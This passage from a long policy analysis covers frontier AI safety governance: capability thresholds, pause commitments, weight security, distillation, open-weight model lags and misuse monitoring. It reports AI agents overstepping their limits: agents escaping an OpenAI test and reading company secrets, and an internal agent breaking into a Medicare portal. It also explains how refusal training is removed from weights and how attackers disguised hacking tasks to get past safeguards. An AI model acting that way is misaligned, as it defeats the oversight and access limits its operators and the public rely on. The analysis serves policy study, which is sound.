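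The largest developers have written their own rules for these decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* both set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind | "High": the model gives such people meaningful help to create known threats | The model gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to add to severe harm |
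| Higher threshold | The model can replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team designing a new weapon | "Critical": the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself | None |
| What follows | Classifiers, vetting of trusted users, constant red-teaming and stronger security | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A written case that the risk is acceptable, before general release |
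| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

The lower thresholds are similar, and all three companies leave the decision to their own staff. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's internal safety group evaluates the safeguards and makes recommendations but does not make the final decision.

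Some of the thresholds use a fixed baseline, as described in the fifth section. For its High threshold, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical team with access to nothing better than the best models of 2023. A competitor's release therefore doesn't change whether a model has crossed these thresholds, though it may change how the company responds if one has.

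The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds concerns an attacker with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which without the model's help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For the higher one, it plans to extend protections at least that strong to more subjects and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Anthropic thinks the danger calls for more than it has promised. Its recommendations for the whole industry would require a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe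 with stolen weights.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In a post explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported did not settle the question. In such cases the company applies the stricter safeguards, which in practice gives it a margin of safety.

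Setting a threshold in advance is less useful if the company works out its response only once the model is nearly ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to abilities at its higher threshold, Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might present critical cybersecurity risks and introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

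### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

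On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and with separate recommendations for the industry. It gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements. For example, RAND had reported that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible.

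Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their protections. But these promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that crossed the higher biology threshold but lacked that ability would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

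In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much. Supporters of the change preferred flexibility. Semafor quoted a board member who did not want the company to go on "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The comparison with Ulysses supports the critics. He had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, and a promise to pause is likewise most useful when a company would rather carry on. But a promise that the company will probably break is not much use, and Anthropic at least announced the change before it reached the point of having to pause.

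### Who should set the tolerance

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer earns money from a release, while most of the people who would suffer from an attack are not its customers and have no say in the decision. Even an honest company may be too optimistic about its own product. The financial pressure is also growing. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

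Schuett and colleagues listed four ways to set a threshold: adapting one from another industry, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and looking at the risks people already accept. Each would give outsiders something to compare with a company's own figure. But a company could also apply the methods itself and choose whichever gave the threshold it preferred. The methods can also give different results. People accept much higher risks from driving than from nuclear power, so the result depends heavily on which activity AI most resembles.

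They also recommended that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before release. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. A safety case makes a decision easier to criticise because the developer has to list its tests and safeguards and explain why they are sufficient. However, it doesn't settle how safe a system must be unless someone other than the developer can reject the safety case.

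Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. In November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require testing and limit the speed of development. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would then partly determine how much risk developers may accept.

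Until such rules exist, developers defend their freedom to decide mainly by citing what their competitors would do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind also doubted that one company could slow down alone. Amodei adds that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

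This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker defence of any particular release, because a company can almost always name a less careful competitor. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a developer can slow down to some extent on its own. On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory.

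A voluntary delay lets the company decide when it has done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized earlier pauses at AI companies for this reason. He told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "a good first step", but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

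## Protecting model weights and releasing them openly

Most of the safeguards in the previous section work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without classifiers, account checks or monitoring. NIST AI 800-1 covers theft of the weights in Objective 3.

### What a copy of the weights allows

A copied model keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to remove. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the main direction in which the two differ, and removes that direction from the weights. Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The models largely stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability.

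Nobody can recall weights once they have spread. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down.

Large models need expensive hardware, but a criminal group could rent it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and just holding them in memory takes about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few people own that many, but at $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $60 an hour.

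### Objective 3 of NIST AI 800-1

The developer first estimates how much the risk would rise if someone stole the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested considering who might want the model, how skilled they are and how good the developer's security is. It also suggested hiring specialists to try to break in. If a model is no more capable than those anyone can download, stealing it adds little risk.

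The second step is to match security to that risk. The institute recommended following existing cybersecurity standards and adding protections designed for AI models, such as measures against copying large amounts of data. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in about 37 minutes. If the servers were limited to sending one megabyte per second, copying would take 32 days, giving staff much longer to notice. A page of text is only a few kilobytes, so a server could still answer many customers within such a limit.

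Insiders can get around many defences against outsiders. The institute recommended limiting how many employees can access the weights and requiring two people to act together. For the most dangerous models, it also suggested logging how employees use them. The objective covers any information that would help someone recreate a model, which is often easier to take than the weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

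The guidance describes an insider as an individual involved in developing or deploying the model. Developers now also have to consider their own AI agents as potential insiders. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 read hundreds of stored secrets inside the company.

The strictest recommendation concerns models that are safe only while their weights stay secret. A company should develop such a model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should "adjust or halt further development" if that risk rises. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next training run, partly to improve security, is a rare public example of a developer doing something similar. But the institute did not define "sufficiently", so a company can decide for itself that its security is good enough.

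### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also proposes a more definite scale of five security levels, each of which should probably stop an attack of a certain size.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
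| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

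RAND thought the top security level was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take years and need help from governments.

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of how it protects its model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. It intended these controls to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Its security seems to be around SL3 overall, but below that level against insiders.

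Google DeepMind's framework recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that reach its weapons threshold, and at SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These are targets, not claims that the company has met them. OpenAI describes the controls it requires at its High threshold without using RAND's scale.

Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, but outsiders mostly have to trust them that the defences work. The companies also don't publicly claim to be able to keep out the best-resourced states, which is worrying because those states have the most to gain from a stolen model.

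### Copying abilities through distillation

A competitor can gain some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, without stealing anything from the developer's servers. Many companies also distil their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions.

To distil a competitor's model, a company sends it many questions or tasks through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, which is easy for programming tasks because a computer can test the code by running it. It then fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Answers with worked reasoning are especially useful because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. The new model won't be an exact copy, and it doesn't come with the original's classifiers and account checks.

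In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A model developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers asking similar questions.

It isn't clear whether Objective 3 covers distillation. The institute recommended protection against "extraction attacks", and its glossary definition of unauthorised access includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model's capabilities. But a footnote separates unauthorised access from unauthorised use, in which a customer breaks the terms of service. Distillation through a paid account looks more like unauthorised use.

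On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the US.

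People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models.

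A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this with results for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws that the testers already knew about, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. This is a single private test, and the distillation is only alleged, but imitation alone seems unlikely to explain why GLM-5.1 did better.

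The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why the model lags so far behind on the hardest hacking tasks. A company that mainly collects answers to common problems would get few examples of rare, difficult ones. A lack of computing power could also explain the gap.

Better detection of fake accounts would slow the spread of dangerous abilities if distillation is the main cause of Chinese companies' progress, but it would matter much less if they could make most of that progress without distillation. Nobody outside those companies has the training records needed to tell which is true.

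### The 2024 recommendation to monitor open models

In his 2023 executive order, President Biden also asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the department, published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024 and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time".

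The NTIA's main reason was that it thought existing research could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted to judge open models by their marginal risk, so that they would not face stricter rules than other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also expected restrictions to have real drawbacks.

The NTIA recommended a cycle in which the government collects evidence on open models, evaluates it against set criteria and acts if the risks become too great, such as by restricting access to some weights. It also suggested tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones, because officials can use the delay to study a new ability before it is freely available.

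This was reasonable in July 2024, when no public model could carry out an entire attack on a computer network by itself. The US government has since moved further in favour of open models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release them.

### Arguments over open release

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, argued for open models in its comments on NIST's first draft. Small companies and universities can adapt these models without paying a large developer or asking its permission, which makes it harder for a few firms to control the market. Users can also run them privately, so a hospital can process patient records without sending them to an AI company.

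The Alliance also argues that openness makes models safer, because anyone can study how they work and look for weaknesses that a closed developer might miss or hide. Some research is very hard to do without access to weights. The second section's studies of abilities recovered through fine-tuning, for instance, depended on it.

The AI Alliance objected that NIST's first draft asked developers to monitor use and withdraw access, which they cannot do when the weights are on other people's computers. It wanted the guidance to assign each task to whoever can best carry it out, such as a hosting platform or the company selling an app. NIST's second draft partly did this, and the Alliance later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

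Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accepts many of these benefits. It adds that companies can depend on open models because no supplier can change or withdraw them. But its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open model "persistent and irreversible", for much the same reason.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the Alliance suggests. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker publishes a fix and users install it. If someone finds a way to get weapons advice from an open model, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch. Seger and colleagues made a similar argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), and proposed giving researchers controlled access to the most capable models to get some of the benefits without full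 release.

Defenders can use open models too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used them to fend off OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A company in that position may not want to send its security logs to an outside supplier, and a closed model's safeguards might block the analysis of an attack. The debate over open weights has often lacked real examples like this one, where they reduced harm.

Competition with China makes restrictions harder to justify. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the US has no open alternative at a similar price and performance. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, raises the concern that the US, which has focused on closed frontier models, is losing ground to these cheaper models. Restricting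 only American open models would probably push more users towards Chinese ones and do little to reduce misuse.

### How far open models lag behind

The monitoring that the NTIA recommended is now happening, at least in part. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, the chance of success is:

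p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so their odds differ by a factor of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

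DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some private tests, which show much larger differences. On the public GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have picked favourable benchmarks, or its model may have learned from material similar to the public questions.

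GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's tests give these comparisons:

| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
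| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that this does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In CAISI's test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in a headline that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs, which is only part of an attack.

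Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed the 32-step simulated attack described in the sixth section once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. By then, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 browser tasks, while the leading models gained it in about 20. UK AISI and CAISI published these results four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, and Moonshot released them anyway.

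In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2. The company writes on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and was more than double GLM-5.2's on tests of exploiting flaws. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

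These lags can understate or overstate the real gap. They are measured from the closed models' public release dates, but companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind the most advanced research is longer. For an attacker, the practical gap may be shorter, because CAISI measured the closed models' full ability by turning off some safeguards that public users have to get past. On ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, GLM-5.2 never refused.

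Open models are also cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for DeepSeek V4's weaker capabilities.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers of open models can't rely on monitoring their users, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its version of this method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

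Qi and colleagues tested the protection again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented in 2025. Small changes, such as shuffling the training examples differently, were sometimes enough to defeat it. The original tests had covered a narrow set of attacks, but a real attacker can try as many variations as time and money allow.

*TamperBench* (2026) tried to make such comparisons fairer by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Fine-tuning a model to comply with jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging kind. Some defences did better than others, but the results don't show that any of them would stop a determined attacker.

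Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has given better results for small language models, as the previous section described. It is unlikely to do much to prevent misuse for hacking, because a model needs to understand software flaws to write and repair software.

A developer can also assume that attackers will remove a model's safeguards, and test the model without them before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it fine-tuned to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even then, the model generally performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and OpenAI released it. This seems the most realistic way to assess an open model, because it measures what people will be able to do with the weights. It can't account for better methods developed later, so a margin of safety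 matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

The leading Chinese models are much further from being safe to release in this sense. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time without changing the weights. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found similar weaknesses.

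### What a few months' head start is worth

If open models match a closed model's dangerous abilities within months, safeguards on the closed model can prevent most misuse of those abilities only until then. In the previous section's invented example, an unprotected model added 0.18 successful attacks a year. If an equally capable open model appeared after six months, perfect safeguards on the closed one would prevent at most:

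0.18 × 6/12 = 0.09 attacks

After that, anyone the closed model refused could use the open one. The safeguards would still matter for whatever the newest closed models can do that open ones can't, and open models need time to catch up with each new closed model.

The head start is more valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Users who have installed the fixes remain protected against those flaws after open models catch up.

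Defenders gain much less from six months' warning of a model that can help make a biological virus than of one that can help with hacking, because they have no comparably quick remedy for a biological virus. The case against releasing weights is therefore stronger for biological abilities than for hacking, where defenders benefit from the same models.

Developers of open models can give defenders a longer head start by delaying the release of weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested offering a model through the developer's own service first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, delaying the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to run some tests but far too short for most software users to repair their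 systems. A delay of several months would help defenders more, though a company whose reputation depends on releasing weights quickly would be reluctant to accept one.

American guidance can't require that of a Chinese company, but the Chinese government could. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites policy analysts who say Beijing might soon change its rules as Chinese models approach the frontier. Beijing would have to weigh the security risks against the benefits of open release, which has won Chinese companies users around the world.

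## Monitoring use, reporting incidents and publishing information

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. After publishing the weights, the developer depends on other companies and the public to notice misuse. Objective 6 of NIST AI 800-1 covers monitoring for misuse and responding to it, and Objective 7 covers what information to share with others.

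### Who can see what

Suppose a criminal writes scam messages with a marketing app that runs on another company's model. The app maker has the criminal's account and payment details, but the model's developer may see only a stream of requests from the app maker, with thousands of users mixed together. The cloud company sees chip usage and billing records, and the victim sees a message but doesn't know which model wrote it.

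The U.S. AI Safety Institute described a role for each group in the second draft:

| | What they can usually see | What the guidance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial developer | Requests and answers on its own service | Monitor for misuse, respond to it and report it |
| Cloud company | Customers' identity and chip use, but rarely conversations | Protect the weights with security that matches the risk |
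| Model hosting platform | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Set terms of service, monitor for misuse and report it |
| Application maker | Its own users' accounts and requests | Add safeguards suited to the app, using the developer's information |
| App store | Apps, reviews and complaints | Set terms of service, monitor for misuse and report it |
| User or member of the public | Their own conversations, or the harm itself | Report misuse and flaws in the model |

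Government agencies also have a role because they can study sensitive threats in classified settings and prosecute offenders. The guidance is far less detailed for the other groups than for developers, and mostly describes what those groups "can" do.

The institute recommended that developers ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and share what they find, because no single party sees everything. For open-weight models, it suggested that developers give people a way to send in reports and work with hosting platforms to counter versions modified for misuse. A platform can delete a version advertised as answering any request, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

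Sometimes a platform can see how a model is being used when the model's developer can't. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware that queried a language model for commands while running. The malware used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, and sent its requests through Hugging Face's online service, where Qwen's developer could not see them.

### Screening by machine, then by people

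The institute suggested monitoring in tiers, with a cheap automated filter scanning everything and people checking what it flags. This saves money, and staff read fewer private conversations.

The difficulty is that serious misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is seriously harmful, which makes 100. A filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

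true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The filter raises about a thousand false alarms for each true one, even though it sounds very accurate. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need over 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

A second automated tier makes the work manageable. Suppose a more capable and expensive model examines the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 94 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in 12 is now harmful. A team of 12 could check them all, though six harmful conversations a day would still be missed.

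The false alarm rate matters most here. Cutting the first filter's rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 90,000 false alarms a day, while raising its catch rate from 99% to 99.5% would find one more harmful conversation every two days.

A developer can also look for repeated flags on one account, but false alarms aren't random. A virology student may set off the same filter every evening. If false alarms were random, an innocent user with 100 conversations would have only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more.

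Monitoring still reduces users' privacy. In this example, staff would read about 365,000 harmless conversations a year, some of them about illness, debt or marriage, and software would scan all the others. People who know this may stop asking about sensitive subjects. The guidance tells developers to maintain users' privacy but gives little detail on how to do so, including how long to keep flagged conversations and who may read them.

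Developers can monitor use in part by looking first for patterns across conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations, leaves out private details and groups similar ones together for staff to examine. Anthropic said this had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed. This approach works less well for detecting a lone attacker, whose conversations may not form a group.

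The last tier is human judgement, which can also fail. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a Canadian user's conversations about gun violence, and the company banned the account. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have helped, but it would send police to the homes of many more people who were writing fiction or venting.

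### What developers' misuse reports show

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish accounts of misuse they have found. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November, it described a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

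The attackers in the second case divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing. A filter that judges one request at a time would have trouble detecting this. The model also reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, and these mistakes slowed the attackers down.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It thought most were using AI to speed up old methods, such as writing scam messages in better English. Google had reached a similar conclusion that January. Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation, described in the previous section, is also a misuse report, though the harm was mainly to Anthropic.

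These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but they don't reliably show how common misuse is, because they include only what the company detected and chose to publish. They also can't cover open-weight models that people run privately. They rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without the model, which is needed to estimate marginal risk. Outsiders also struggle to check the details. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report lacked the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers.

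Accurate counts can still mislead. American companies that find sexual images of children must report them to a national clearing house. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, new features for uploading images or better detection, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. Such numbers would be much more useful alongside figures on how many conversations a company screened, how many accounts it banned and how many bans it later reversed.

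### Protection and payment for outside researchers

A monitoring system can't easily distinguish a researcher testing a jailbreak from an attacker using one. The researcher may lose their account or face legal action for breaking the terms of service, so a careful researcher might not run the test.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers offer a safe harbour, a published promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy should explain how to report a flaw, when the researcher may publish it and how the developer will respond. Developers could also give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

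The other recommendation is to pay bounties to people who find flaws. Software companies have done this for decades, but bounties suit AI models less well. A software flaw is usually one mistake that a programmer can fix, while a jailbreak may be one of thousands of wordings that get past a model's safeguards, and blocking it may not stop the others.

Bounties can buy a lot of testing for little money. Anthropic paid $55,000 in its public classifier challenge of February 2025, or about $15 for each hour participants spent, and most participants got nothing. That same year, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological misuse. A criminal might pay more for a method that works, so bounties probably attract people who were already inclined to be honest.

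Safe harbours have spread less evenly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, found that companies' existing protections mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways to steal customers' data. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter to ask for wider protection. Companies still treat conventional security research differently from research on jailbreaks. When Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, it excluded jailbreaks and told people to report them through the product's feedback button.

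Google's reason, that fixing such problems takes long-term work across many reports, is fair. But a feedback button offers no legal protection, payment or promise of a reply. A safe harbour for good-faith safety research would place very little burden on a company, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it out.

### How fast a developer must report

NIST AI 800-1 sets no deadline for reporting misuse. It asks developers to define which events they will report and to share verified cases in a standard format with others, such as incident databases and rival developers. Laws and the EU's Code of Practice are more specific:

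| | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

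California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The EU AI Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay", and the Code's deadlines in days apply to companies that have signed it. The EU gives less time for worse incidents, which seems the most sensible approach, though staff may have to classify an incident before they understand it.

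Short deadlines produce earlier warnings but less detailed reports. To address this, the Code provides for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The public will learn less about incidents than regulators do. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, from 1 January 2027 the emergency office must send the Legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 requires these reports to combine and anonymise the cases, so readers may not be able to tell which company was involved.

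### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Two cases from 2026 show how the deadlines would work. Like the Hugging Face break-in, both began with a company's own use of its models rather than misuse by a customer.

The first incident happened early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

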